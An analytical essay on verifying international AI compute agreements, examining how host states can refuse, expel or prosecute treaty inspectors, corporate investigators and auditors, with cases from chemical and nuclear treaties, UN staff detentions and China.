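# Verifying AI agreements when the inspected state can expel or prosecute investigators

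## How checking a state's AI depends on its consent

In arms control, verification means checking whether the other parties to an agreement are keeping it. Governments have verified limits on weapons for more than sixty years, using satellites, paperwork, sensors and on-site inspections. Since about 2023, a small group of researchers has been working out how states could verify limits on advanced AI. Most of their proposals require cooperation at some stage from the host state, the state whose territory, companies or data centres others want to check.

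Short of force, an inspecting party (the state or international body that does the checking) can enter a sovereign state only with that state's consent. The host consents when it ratifies a treaty, but it must consent again when it accepts the list of inspectors (which lawyers call designation), when its consulate issues their visas, and when a guard opens the gate. It can refuse at any of these points. Refusing may breach the treaty, and other states may punish the breach, but the inspectors still cannot enter without the host's consent.

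Governments also bargain over how much access to grant. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors needed to visit the site, but every visit was also an opportunity for espionage. The two sides never agreed on a comprehensive ban. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the one category that required intrusive inspection.

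### What an AI agreement would need checked

Suppose several states agree that training a model with more than a set amount of computation requires a licensing body's approval, or that every very large model must pass certain safety tests before wide release. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reduces checking such rules to verifying two claims. The first is that declared computing, which owners of AI chips have reported to the verifiers, complies with the rules. The second is that no large undeclared computing exists.

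Each claim can fail in two ways. A declaration can be false because the company did not run the training it reported, or it can be true but describe something the rules forbid. Undeclared work can run during unaccounted-for hours on a cluster the verifiers know about, or on a cluster they don't know about. If verifiers can rule out all four possibilities, no large violation remains, except perhaps one made up of small violations of each kind.

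A rational cheat will pick whichever of the four is least likely to lead to discovery. So the chance that a regime catches a violation is roughly the smallest of the four separate chances:

P(regime) ≈ min(P(false declaration), P(declared breach), P(hidden use of a known cluster), P(hidden cluster))

If inspectors would catch 95 percent of false declarations but only 30 percent of hidden clusters, the regime is only 30 percent effective against a state that chooses to hide a cluster. Expelling inspectors can create a similar weak point. A host that bars them from its declared data centres may leave the search for hidden ones unaffected, since much of that search happens from outside the country, and still make the whole regime only as effective as remote monitoring of the declared sites.

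AI needs data, algorithms and electricity as well as chips. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues for counting chips because computing hardware is a physical asset, and so easier to put under verifiable controls than data or algorithms. Baker and colleagues add that electricity has too many other uses to be a suitable thing to count, and that data and code take up almost no space. In the *Summary* of its verification research, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to AI development, recommends tracking chips rather than the buildings that house them, because many data centres train no AI and few firms can make the most advanced chips.

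A large training run is hard to hide because it needs an industrial site with a power supply and a cooling plant. The most powerful models of 2024 took about 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. A chip that can do 10^15 operations a second, and achieves 40 percent of that in practice, does about 3.5 × 10^19 in a day. The whole run therefore needs roughly 290,000 chip-days, or about 5,000 chips for two months. Baker and colleagues set their scope at this scale, with thousands of high-end chips working for several months.

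The same calculation shows the weakness of counting chips. Ten sites with 500 chips each could supply the same 290,000 chip-days if engineers can make distant sites train together efficiently, which Harack and colleagues assume as a deliberately pessimistic premise. Better algorithms lower the total needed. Daley points out that reasoning models can also gain abilities without a new training run, by computing for longer when they answer. Counting chips can therefore give warning of powerful systems, but negotiators would have to keep revising the measure.

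Inspection also gives a state that is complying with the agreement a reason to refuse. To confirm that a training run stayed under a limit, a monitor might ask about chip inventories, the wiring between chips, network traffic and the workload itself. Daley notes that a rival could use the answers to work out how fast the country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which facilities do national-security work.

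### Three families of methods

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways of detecting unauthorised training runs and data centres, and sorts them by whose cooperation they need. National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence, which it can use without the suspected state's consent. Access-dependent methods work only while the host state lets people or equipment in. They include routine visits, permanent on-site inspectors, and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a place that one party suspects. Hardware-dependent methods require chipmakers to build reporting features into advanced chips.

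| Family | Method | Evasion that Wasil and colleagues foresee |
|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Remote sensing | Build underground, or pump the heat into a large body of water |
| | Whistleblowers | Keep the organisation small and secret |
| | Energy monitoring | Mask the power use, or build inside a power plant |
| | Customs data | Make chips at home, or use older ones |
| | Financial intelligence | Buy through shell companies |
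| Access-dependent | Data centre inspections | Hide hardware, doctor the logs |
| | Chip factory inspections | Hide production capacity |
| | AI developer inspections | Conceal code, or work in an organisation not registered as an AI developer |
| Hardware-dependent | Chip location tracking | Alter the chip, fake the location |
| | Chip-based reporting | Alter the firmware and drivers, spread the training out |

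Wasil and colleagues define access-dependent methods as those that need the suspected state's approval. For these methods, the table lists ways a state could hide something from inspectors it has let into the country, but it omits the simplest evasion, which is to keep them out.

The families are also less distinct than they appear in the table. Whistleblowers count as national technical means here, but they are subject to the host's police. In case the host cuts them off, Wasil and colleagues propose regular face-to-face interviews, which again require access. Chip-based methods change when consent is needed. The states that make the chips decide on the design, and no inspector has to cross a border afterwards, but the chip's reports can get out only if people in the host state leave it connected and don't tamper with it.

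Harack and colleagues think that, without a state's consent, other states can learn the broad shape of its activity, such as its investments in chips and power, but cannot reliably learn the details of its computations. So a foreign government may well find a large data centre on its own, but it will struggle to find out what the owner runs there. According to MIRI, states could use current technology to start inspecting data centres almost immediately, with inspectors counting chips, looking for tampering and setting up cameras, but only under an agreement that grants physical access.

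Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could, in a full version, verify compliance by itself. One uses security features inside the AI chips. Two use devices that verifiers attach outside the chips, one to tap the network between them and the other to measure quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. The chip and device layers still need research before they could withstand a determined state. The layers that rely on people need much less preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work.

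Baker and colleagues describe the six layers as largely independent. That seems right for technical failures, since a flaw in a chip's security doesn't affect an interview. But a host that withdraws consent can disrupt several layers on the same day by sending the interviewers home, unplugging the taps and sensors, and warning its engineers against talking to foreigners. Of the six, Baker and colleagues mark only national intelligence as something a state might manage unilaterally. They foresee refusal to cooperate, and suggest that an agreement could make it a violation in its own right, or that the other parties could presume that it conceals one (adverse inference). With either step, the other parties would know how to react, but not what is running in the data centre.

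### Who has inspected whom

Past treaties give some idea of what hosts have been willing to sign. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, using a database kept by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. They distinguish treaties whose parties inspect each other from those that set up their own inspectorate and those that borrow inspectors from an existing organisation.

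Treaties between two states use mutual inspection 95 percent of the time and an institution's inspectors 4.9 percent of the time. In treaties with more parties, the institutional share rises to 47.4 percent. Andersson Sundén and colleagues give two reasons: hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate, and a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as an enemy's accusation.

When two states inspect each other, a state that expels the other's inspectors risks having its own expelled in return. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and monitored what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Had Moscow expelled the Americans, it could have expected to lose its access to the Utah plant. An international body cannot retaliate in this way because it has no territory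 from which to expel anyone. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities, but it depends on its member states to respond if a host expels its inspectors. Past practice favours an international inspectorate for an AI agreement with many parties, but a host could expel those inspectors without fear of a like-for-like response.

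Institutional inspectors use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point to the IAEA's cameras and seals, and to the 337 facilities in the network that detects nuclear tests. They conclude that an AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous monitoring of computing, with visits as a backstop. They may be right, but the ratio is weak evidence. They give it without the underlying counts, and a few large organisations could account for most of it. A camera in a declared facility also stays there only as long as the host allows, even if inspectors watch it from far away. And the database records what treaties provide for, not what hosts later allowed.

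### What exists in late 2026

No international AI agreement with inspections appears to be in force as of early December 2026. The United States and China, the two states that matter most, said after a September summit in Washington that they would hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported no major breakthroughs. The dialogue is supposed to cover sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing these methods would not require either state to let the other test its models.

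In November, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. His account, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), includes no means of checking the promise, which would be hard to check. Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI-enabled weapons, the closest match in their survey, as verifiable only to a very limited extent today and to a limited extent after five years of serious effort. They rate rules on computing in data centres as not verifiable today but verifiable after the same five years of effort.

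In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The United States did not join them (Hallas, 2026, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*). Washington has preferred to deal with its own companies. Under a recent accord, American AI labs are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), but this domestic arrangement gives foreign inspectors no right of entry.

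The more ambitious schemes are still only proposals. Daley sketches one in which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a threshold. A joint secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and, if something looked wrong, ask for managed access, which is entry under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets. Daley assumes that both governments value the resulting warning enough to accept this, but acknowledges that the assumption may fail, especially for a country that expects its lead to last. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group that includes American and Chinese researchers, likewise treat mutually acceptable arrangements as still to be identified through further research, testing, and talks with public authorities and industry.

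### What a host state can do

Whatever form an agreement takes, a government that no longer wants people finding things out on its territory has roughly eight measures to choose from. Some may be lawful under a given treaty and others not, and a host can combine them. It can:

1. Refuse entry, by denying visas or turning inspectors back at the border.
2. Reject named people, while professing to accept inspection in general.
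3. Close sites, or the parts of them that matter.
4. Remove devices such as cameras, seals and sensors, or cut their connections.
5. Outlaw the information, by making it a crime to collect it or send it abroad.
6. Prosecute investigators, or forbid them to leave the country.
7. Prosecute their sources, including employees who answered questions.
8. End the mandate, by leaving the agreement or letting it lapse.

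## What legally protects treaty inspectors, and how a host can still exclude them

Official inspectors have some legal protection against most of these eight measures. Treaties regulate how a host accepts inspectors, admits them and lets them leave, and protect them and their evidence while they are in the country. The fullest rules are in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, which governs inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Nuclear inspectors work under agreements between each state and the IAEA, modelled on the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). Experts who investigate for the United Nations rely on a 1946 convention. Drafters of rules for an AI inspectorate will probably start from these texts. Both the chemical and nuclear rules let the host lawfully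 exclude particular people.

### Designation and visas

The OPCW sends each state a list of everyone it proposes to designate, with their name, nationality, rank and qualifications, and the IAEA does much the same. After that step, the designation clauses in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements* differ from those in the chemical annex.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | IAEA model agreement |
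|---|---|---|
| State gives no answer within 30 days | Counts as acceptance | Does not count as acceptance |
| State objects to an inspector it accepted earlier | Takes effect after 30 days | Inspector comes off the list, with no waiting period |
| State objects after notice of an inspection | Forbidden for that inspection | No rule against it |
| Visas | Within 30 days, for multiple entries, valid at least two years | "As quickly as possible" |
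| State keeps rejecting people | Director-General refers it to the Executive Council | Director General refers it to the Board |

For states that have adopted it, a later supplement to the nuclear rules, the Additional Protocol, makes silence count as acceptance after three months.

A host's power to exclude inspectors depends heavily on whether it can object after receiving notice of an inspection. The IAEA announces a routine inspection between a day and a week ahead and names the inspectors, so the state can object to the person it least wants. But a state notified of a chemical inspection must accept the team as named.

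Neither text obliges a state to give reasons, and a host can use its right to reject named people to remove the most important experts from a team. Suppose an AI inspectorate proposes 60 inspectors, of whom eight know enough about large training clusters to recognise a doctored log. The host rejects those eight and accepts the other 52. It looks cooperative because it has approved 87 percent of the list, but nobody left can do the main job. If the inspectorate proposes eight substitutes, the chemical weapons rules give the host another 30 days to reject them. The host can repeat this for months without missing a deadline. In 2023, Iran used its right selectively against some of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors.

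The only check on a state's power to refuse inspectors is political. The Chemical Weapons Convention's verification annex requires a state to accept enough inspectors to allow for rotation, but it gives no number. Persistent refusals go to the OPCW's Executive Council or the IAEA's Board, both made up of governments, and neither the annex nor the IAEA text sets a deadline for them to act.

A host can also exclude an inspector by withholding a visa. The two-year visa required by the Chemical Weapons Convention helps because inspectors already hold it before anyone chooses a site, so the host cannot delay a particular visit by processing a visa slowly. But the host still has to issue the visa, and Syria has withheld visas from OPCW staff despite the rule.

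### Protection inside the country

Once a chemical inspection team lands, the host must admit it immediately and help it reach the site within 12 hours. From arrival to departure, the inspectors have a diplomat's inviolability and criminal immunity, so the host may not arrest, detain or prosecute them. After they leave, they keep only functional immunity, which covers what they did in the course of their duties.

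Nuclear inspectors generally have less legal protection. The IAEA's *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1959) treats them as experts on mission, who have privileges only so far as their work requires, according to the text printed in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1975). The 1946 UN convention uses the same category, and its section 22 gives experts immunity from arrest and detention during a mission, and lasting immunity from legal process for what they said, wrote or did as part of it.

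Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host that believes an inspector has abused their immunity must consult the OPCW's Director-General. Only the Director-General can lift the immunity, and must do so expressly. The host cannot lawfully decide by itself that the inspector is a spy and put them on trial. It can object to the inspector, who then loses the right to inspect there 30 days later.

The same annex also protects the team's evidence. The host may not search or seize the team's papers, records, samples or approved equipment, although it may check at the border that the equipment matches the approved list. The team may use codes and may contact headquarters throughout its stay. In return, the host can keep part of every sample and ask for copies of the data, which makes it harder for inspectors to invent a finding and gives the host a fair chance to dispute one.

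For AI, the nearest equivalents to a chemical sample would be chip serial numbers, workload logs and digital fingerprints of a model. Inspectors who send these home every evening lose little if the host expels them. But under the IAEA's model agreement, a state that considers a facility's design information especially sensitive can have the agency study the documents on the state's premises instead of sending them abroad. AI companies will want the same treatment for code and model weights, and if they got it, expelled inspectors would keep only their notes on what they had seen there.

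Finally, the host must give the team safe conduct to a point of exit. Together with the ban on arrest, this should rule out an exit ban, an order forbidding a person to leave the country. Countries the team crosses on its way home must also protect its papers and samples.

### Who decides what counts as official work

Two disputes over section 22 reached the International Court of Justice. Both concerned human rights experts in conflict with their own governments.

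In 1985, a UN sub-commission asked one of its members, the Romanian Dumitru Mazilu, for a report on human rights and youth. Romania later told the UN that he was too ill to write it. Mazilu wrote that he was willing to travel to Geneva, but that the authorities refused him a travel permit and were pressing him to give up the report. The UN's telegrams did not reach him, and its office in Bucharest could not find him. Romania argued that an expert's privileges begin only when he leaves on a trip for his mission, and that in his own country they cover only his actual work on it.

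The International Court of Justice's *Applicability of Article VI, Section 22, of the Convention* (1989) unanimously rejected that argument. Section 22 protects experts whether or not they travel, and protects them against their own state unless it entered a valid reservation when joining the convention. The UN had asked only whether the section applied, so the judges did not rule on whether Romania had broken it. The opinion came more than two years after Mazilu first failed to appear in Geneva, and a week before a revolution overthrew the Romanian government. By then he had got his report out through private channels.

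The other case began when Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer who reported to the UN on the independence of judges, commented on litigation in Malaysia in a 1995 magazine interview. Two companies sued him for defamation, each asking for about $12 million, and other suits followed. The UN Secretary-General certified that he had spoken as part of his mission. A Malaysian judge treated the certificate as a mere opinion, and the country's highest court described Cumaraswamy as "an unpaid, part-time provider of information".

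In *Difference Relating to Immunity from Legal Process of a Special Rapporteur* (1999), the International Court of Justice held by fourteen votes to one that the rapporteur was immune. It said the Secretary-General's finding creates a presumption of immunity, which national courts may set aside only for the most compelling reasons. It also held that Malaysia's government should have passed the finding to its courts, and that those courts should have settled the question of immunity before anything else. Judge Koroma dissented because he thought the Court should have examined the facts to decide whether the rapporteur had spoken as part of his mission, instead of relying on the finding of another UN organ.

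Functional immunity covers only what inspectors do as part of their official work, so its value depends on who decides whether an act qualifies. An inspector who photographs the substation beside a data centre may be estimating its power supply or collecting targets for an air force, and the photograph would be the same in either case. If the host decides which it was, the immunity gives very little protection. The International Court of Justice's 1999 opinion lets the inspector's organisation make the initial determination. But that opinion took more than two years to obtain, and it was decisive only because Malaysia had already accepted a treaty clause making such opinions decisive, which Romania had refused to accept.

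Reservations leave a larger gap. In a reservation published by the IAEA, Britain declined to promise its own citizens several of the privileges in the 1959 nuclear agreement, including an expert's immunity from arrest. South Korea withheld most of an official's privileges from locally recruited staff. A state that wanted to keep the power to arrest its own nationals could make a similar reservation when it joined an AI agreement, and few other governments would notice.

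### Where immunity failed

Moncef Kartas, who held Tunisian and German nationality, worked for the UN panel that investigated breaches of the arms embargo on Libya. Tunisian police arrested him at Tunis airport in March 2019 on suspicion of spying, partly because of a radio receiver that picks up signals from aircraft, an obvious tool for tracing illegal arms flights. The UN asserted his immunity, and Tunisia replied that the case concerned conduct outside his UN work. Tunisia held him for about two months before a court released him. Tunisia was a party to the 1946 convention and had an elected government, conditions under which the 1999 opinion should have been most likely to protect him.

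The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) had monitored the conflict in eastern Ukraine since 2014. It evacuated its foreign monitors after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, and Russia blocked the renewal of the mission's mandate. The Russian-backed authorities in Luhansk and Donetsk then detained Ukrainian members of the mission who had stayed behind. A Luhansk court sentenced two of them, Dmytro Shabanov and Maksym Petrov, to 13 years for treason. In 2024 a Donetsk court sentenced a third, Vadym Golda, to 14 years for espionage. Immunity for official acts is supposed to continue after a mission ends, but these men no longer had a functioning mission there to defend them.

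The largest case is in Yemen, where the Houthi movement controls the capital and much of the north. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for release of personnel detained by Houthis in Yemen* (2026) counted 73 UN personnel in detention in June. By 25 November there were around 70, some of whom had been held for years, according to Xinhua's *Senior UN official calls for release of UN staff detained in Yemen* (2026). The Houthis released one man in October, Sami al-Kalabi of the UN envoy's office, whom they had held since 2024 (News, *UN welcomes release of staffer detained by Houthis in Yemen*, 2026).

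Another detainee, Mohammad el Shami of the UN human rights office, died in custody. Xinhua's *UN calls for release of staffers detained by Houthis* (2026) reported that he was the second UN staff member to do so and that the Houthis had released his body. A week later the UN's human rights chief was still demanding its return, according to Al-Monitor's *UN rights chief demands Houthis return body of Yemeni staff member* (2026). El Shami's family learned of his death more than a month after it happened.

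The Houthis have also begun to use their courts. In August their prosecutors questioned a health consultant for the UN children's agency for a second time, amid allegations of torture, according to Arab News' *Houthis question 4 abducted aid, UN staff amid torture fears* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Yemen* (2026) reports that the Houthis had sent at least eight human rights and humanitarian workers for prosecution since 18 August, on espionage-related charges that carry the death penalty. The UN maintains that all its personnel, including Yemenis, are immune for their official acts. The Court held the same in Mazilu's case, but that ruling has not freed the detainees.

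None of these people was a weapons inspector with a diplomat's inviolability, and neither the Houthis nor the authorities in Luhansk and Donetsk were recognised governments with treaties to protect. So Yemen is weak evidence of what China or the United States would do to an AI inspector. Tunisia is better evidence. The harm there was two months in prison and a disrupted investigation.

The pattern in who suffered carries over more easily. Kartas was a dual national, the three OSCE staff were Ukrainians, and el Shami was a Yemeni. This is partly because international missions employ many local people, and the OSCE had already moved its foreigners out. But a host also treats its own nationals differently. It can end the matter by sending a foreigner home, but it can't do that with a citizen, who may instead be charged with treason. A second passport doesn't help much, since many governments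 refuse to let another country's consul visit someone they regard as their own citizen. Ali Ahmad (2026), in *How Houthi detentions are choking Yemen's humanitarian lifeline*, asked whether international agencies can protect the Yemeni staff on whom their work depends, and on the record so far they cannot.

### Why hosts distrust inspectors

Hosts have good reasons to want a veto. From 1991 the UN Special Commission searched Iraq for banned weapons, largely with experts on loan from governments. Iraq complained that some of them were spying for the United States. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that this was true, though many outsiders had dismissed the complaint as an excuse because Iraq was also obstructing the inspections. US intelligence had hidden listening equipment in the radio system that relayed pictures from the commission's monitoring cameras, and had used it to intercept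 Iraqi military communications. Such intercepts could help plan an air strike as well as find hidden weapons. The body that replaced the commission employed its inspectors directly as UN staff.

Immunity prevents a host in Iraq's position from lawfully arresting an inspector it suspects of spying. If the host also had to prove its suspicion before excluding anyone, it might have to reveal how it watches foreign spies. The right to reject inspectors without giving reasons is a fair exchange for their immunity, provided there is some limit on how often a host can use it.

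The United States has similar protections. Congress's 1998 law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. It also bars sending samples collected in the United States to laboratories abroad. The convention's annex contains no general right to refuse inspections on security grounds, and it lets inspectors send samples off-site for analysis in at least two OPCW-designated laboratories. For nuclear inspections, the US Code section *IAEA inspections and visits* excludes nationals of any country that the United States lists as a sponsor of terrorism and requires American officials to accompany inspectors at all times.

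Washington can defend each of these limits, and constant escorts are normal practice. The power to refuse inspections is much more serious, even if no president ever uses it, because other governments can copy it. Almost any data centre that trains frontier models has some bearing on national security. If China and the United States each passed a law with this power for an AI agreement, either could bar inspectors from every site that mattered without breaking its own law.

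### Choices for an AI inspectorate

Inspectors' nationality is probably the hardest choice. A host would have less reason to fear espionage if inspectors came from neutral countries and were employed directly by the inspectorate, not on loan to it. But much of the world's experience with very large training clusters is in American and Chinese companies, so a rule against rivals' nationals would exclude many of the best candidates. One compromise is to let each party exclude a few nationalities when it joins, with the list fixed from then on so that everyone can see how many specialists remain. In any case, the inspectorate should never send people to a country that could claim them as citizens, even if they hold a second nationality and travel on that passport.

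The inspectorate also needs substitutes. If a host rejects a share *q* of the people proposed, the inspectorate has to propose *n*/(1 − *q*) to end up with *n*. To field 12 specialists, it needs 24 candidates if the host rejects half and 60 if it rejects four-fifths. There may not be 60 suitable people available. A cap on rejections would help more than a longer list. If each party could reject up to a third of the specialists in each field in any year without giving reasons, and needed the governing body's approval to reject more, 18 candidates would be enough to guarantee 12. The cap has to apply field by field, or a host could use all its rejections on the eight people who can read the logs. Negotiators should also copy two rules from the Chemical Weapons Convention: silence counts as acceptance, and a host can't remove anyone from a team once it has notice of the visit.

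When the agreement takes effect, each host should issue every inspector in the pool a multiple-entry visa valid for at least two years. It should stagger the expiry dates so that it cannot remove everyone by failing to renew visas in a single month. Inspectors should have full immunity from arrest while they are in the country, with no reservations for a party's own nationals. If immunity covered only official acts, a host could hold an inspector for months while disputing whether an act was official.

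Even then, the inspectorate should not hire local people for exposed work. Petrov was an interpreter, and interpreters, drivers and office staff hear and carry much of what an inspector learns. Recruiting them abroad and rotating them costs more, and the inspectorate would lose people who know the country and notice when an answer is odd. It would still be worth doing in any state that prosecutes its citizens for helping foreigners. It would not protect the data centre's own engineers, however. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors may interview a facility's staff only with the host's representatives present, and the immunities cover the inspection team but not the employees they interview.

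## Relying on consultants, auditors and journalists

Treaty inspectors are a small minority of the people who investigate companies abroad. Corporate investigators find out who really owns a supplier, auditors inspect factories for the brands that buy from them, expert networks arrange calls between investors and engineers, and journalists interview anyone willing. They all work under the host state's ordinary law and have no immunity. An AI agreement could easily come to depend on such people, because they are already at work and no international AI inspectorate exists. The outside safety auditors that American labs are to hire by the end of December will probably be private contractors too.

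### Corporate investigators in China

Peter Humphrey, a British former journalist, and his American wife, Yu Yingzeng, ran ChinaWhys, a small Shanghai firm that did background checks and fraud investigations for foreign companies. In 2013 the drug maker GlaxoSmithKline hired them to look into a former employee it suspected of making anonymous accusations of bribery. Police detained the couple that July. Prosecutors accused them of illegally obtaining and selling more than 250 items of private information, including household registrations, property documents and phone records. After 13 months in detention, they were tried in a single day (China IPR, 2014). The court sentenced Humphrey to two and a half years in prison and a fine of 200,000 yuan (about $32,500), and Yu to two years and a fine of 150,000 yuan (The Japan Times, 2014). Both said they hadn't known that what they did was a crime.

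Buying phone records is an offence in many countries, but investigators in China had long used them to check, for example, whether a purchasing manager secretly owned a supplier. *Foreigners jailed for obtaining private data* (Wei, 2014) described the case as the first prosecution of foreigners for an illegal investigation. The couple could have read the law carefully and still misjudged the risk, because nobody had enforced it against people like them.

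Ten years later, in March 2023, police raided and closed the Beijing office of Mintz Group, a larger firm from New York that investigates fraud and checks people's backgrounds. They detained the five employees there, all Chinese nationals. Mintz said that it was licensed to do business in China and had received no legal notice of any case, Hong Kong Free Press reported. Days later the foreign ministry accused the firm of "illegal business operations".

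In July Beijing's statistics bureau found that Mintz had carried out 37 "foreign-related statistical investigations" without approval between March 2019 and July 2022. It fined the company 10.69 million yuan, about $1.5 million (CNN, 2023). Half of this sum was confiscated proceeds from the work and half was a penalty (Insurance Journal, 2023). The proceeds come to about 144,000 yuan, or $20,000, per investigation, which looks more like the price of a background check than of a large survey. The bureau gave no details of the statistics involved.

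The fine did not free the five employees. Eight months after the raid, Beijing police were still investigating them for possible crimes. *Mintz staff stuck in China detention despite warming ties with US* (Leahy and Sun) reported that lawyers could visit them but Mintz could not get them out. Mintz did not confirm until March 2025 that all five were free, and it did not say when the police had released them. Foreign investment in China had just fallen to its lowest level in more than three decades, and *China frees Mintz employees as it woos top global companies* (Wong, 2025) called the release an apparent effort to win over foreign firms. By then Mintz had closed its Beijing and Hong Kong operations, according to Michigan Public (2025).

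In April 2023, weeks after the Mintz raid, police questioned staff at the Shanghai office of Bain & Company, an American management consultancy. They took computers and phones but detained nobody, according to SHRM, an association for personnel managers. In May, state television announced simultaneous raids in several cities on Capvision, an expert network, which charges clients for conversations with specialists. Capvision had more than 300,000 experts, and interviews with them, mostly by telephone, made up 80 percent of its business, according to the broadcasts translated in The East is Read's *China publicizes State Security investigation into consulting firm Capvision*.

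The broadcasts focused on a senior researcher at a state-owned company, identified only as Han. He gave Capvision's clients more than a hundred consultations, over 60 percent of them to overseas clients. When he refused to discuss a product's costs and profit margin, Capvision offered to double his fee. He later downloaded nearly 5,000 files from his employer's internal network, and a court sentenced him to six years in prison for stealing state secrets and passing them abroad. BusinessLIVE (2023) noted that state television did not say whether the authorities had punished Capvision itself. The company promised to take the lead in making its industry compliant.

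### The laws China used, and its reasons

In late April 2023, between the visit to Bain and the broadcasts about Capvision, China's legislature revised the counter-espionage law. The 2014 version covered stealing, buying or illegally providing "state secrets or intelligence". The new version adds "other documents, data, materials, or items related to national security interests". The law firm Faegre Drinker pointed out that it does not define what is related to those interests. The new law also lets state security officers search a suspect's electronic devices and bar the suspect from leaving the country.

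The new law took effect on 1 July, after all the raids. Jeremy Daum, a China specialist at Yale Law School, said in SHRM's digest that it mostly wrote down what the authorities were already doing, and the timing supports this. Courts had already convicted Humphrey and Yu over personal data and Han over state secrets. The case against Mintz rested on 2004 rules that require surveys for foreign clients to go through licensed agencies and, in some cases, to be approved project by project. A questionnaire asking Chinese data centre operators how many chips they run could well fall under the same rules. An exemption from the espionage law alone would leave AI auditors exposed to at least three other charges.

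Chinese state television argued that foreign intelligence services were using consulting firms to collect military, economic and technical secrets in order to contain China. It reported that Capvision had received more than $70 million from over a hundred overseas companies between 2017 and 2020, and that some of its clients had close ties to foreign governments and intelligence agencies. If Han did what the broadcast described, most governments would have prosecuted him. But the evidence comes from the state that accused him, and outsiders have reason to doubt confessions on Chinese state television. It showed Humphrey confessing in 2013, before his trial, and Britain's broadcasting regulator later ruled that the programme had treated him unfairly.

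Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the Communist Party, defended the Mintz fine on economic grounds in *China's penalties on Mintz Group in accordance with laws, regulations* (2023). The commentary pointed out that the firm's Asia chief, a former senior CIA official, had co-written an article on how to do due diligence under the American law against goods made with forced labour in Xinjiang. It conceded that there was little evidence linking the article to the investigation. But its reasoning applies to any private verifier. An ordinary background check can supply evidence for foreign sanctions, so the host may see the person who does it as part of the sanctions campaign. An AI auditor whose report could cut off a country's supply of chips would face the same suspicion, and the host's motive to stop the report would grow with the penalty attached to a bad one.

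### Factory audits in Xinjiang

Western brands hired labour auditors to check whether suppliers in Xinjiang, in north-western China, were using forced labour by Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. Beijing denies that there is any. The authorities let some auditors in, but according to The Trusted Professional, a magazine for New York accountants, the police presence was so heavy that auditors could hardly inspect a factory independently, and China had detained some who tried.

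In September 2020 five organisations said they would no longer audit labour conditions in Xinjiang: Bureau Veritas of France, TÜV SÜD of Germany, RINA of Italy, and the American organisations Sumerra and Worldwide Responsible Accredited Production. Three of the five had conducted or commissioned such audits there, according to the Wall Street Journal report reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *China*. A month later the Better Cotton Initiative, which certifies cotton farms, also withdrew, calling Xinjiang "an increasingly untenable operating environment", as Human Rights Watch (2020) reported. In 2021 the authorities forced the labour auditor Verité to close in China. The Wire China's *Crisis of Confidence* (2022) discusses the closure alongside the much larger audit industry, whose customers include Chinese factories seeking certificates as well as the brands that buy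 from them.

Some of these audits had done harm before the auditors left. *A Letter regarding Xinjiang from Adrian Zenz and Scott Nova* (2020) described how Costco relied on a factory audit when it ordered baby pyjamas from Hetian Taida. The Better Cotton Initiative used a Bureau Veritas audit to justify working with the textile maker Huafu. Zenz and Nova argued that auditors who could not interview workers candidly, but still reported finding no forced labour, might prolong abuses that buyers would otherwise have stopped.

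A little arithmetic shows why such an audit can be worse than none. Suppose that 30 percent of the factories in a region use forced labour. A buyer believes that an audit catches 80 percent of them and never accuses an innocent factory. After a clean report, the buyer's estimate that this factory uses forced labour should fall to

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 0.08

or 8 percent. But if an official sits in on every interview and no worker dares to complain, the audit catches nobody. The chance is still 30 percent, and the buyer now underestimates it almost fourfold. A buyer who knew that the audit was worthless would not be misled, but would still have paid for it, and the auditor would still have put workers at risk by questioning them in front of an official.

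Audits also had weaknesses besides obstruction by the state. ELEVATE, which had carried out more than 10,000 audits in over ten countries, acknowledged in 2019 that such audits are not designed to detect forced labour, according to Global Issues' *Social Audit Reforms and the Labor Rights Ruse* (2020). In Pakistan, RINA certified the Ali Enterprises clothing factory only weeks before a 2012 fire killed more than 250 workers there. So auditors can also miss physical dangers even where no police officer is following them, particularly when the factory wants a certificate and the auditor wants more business.

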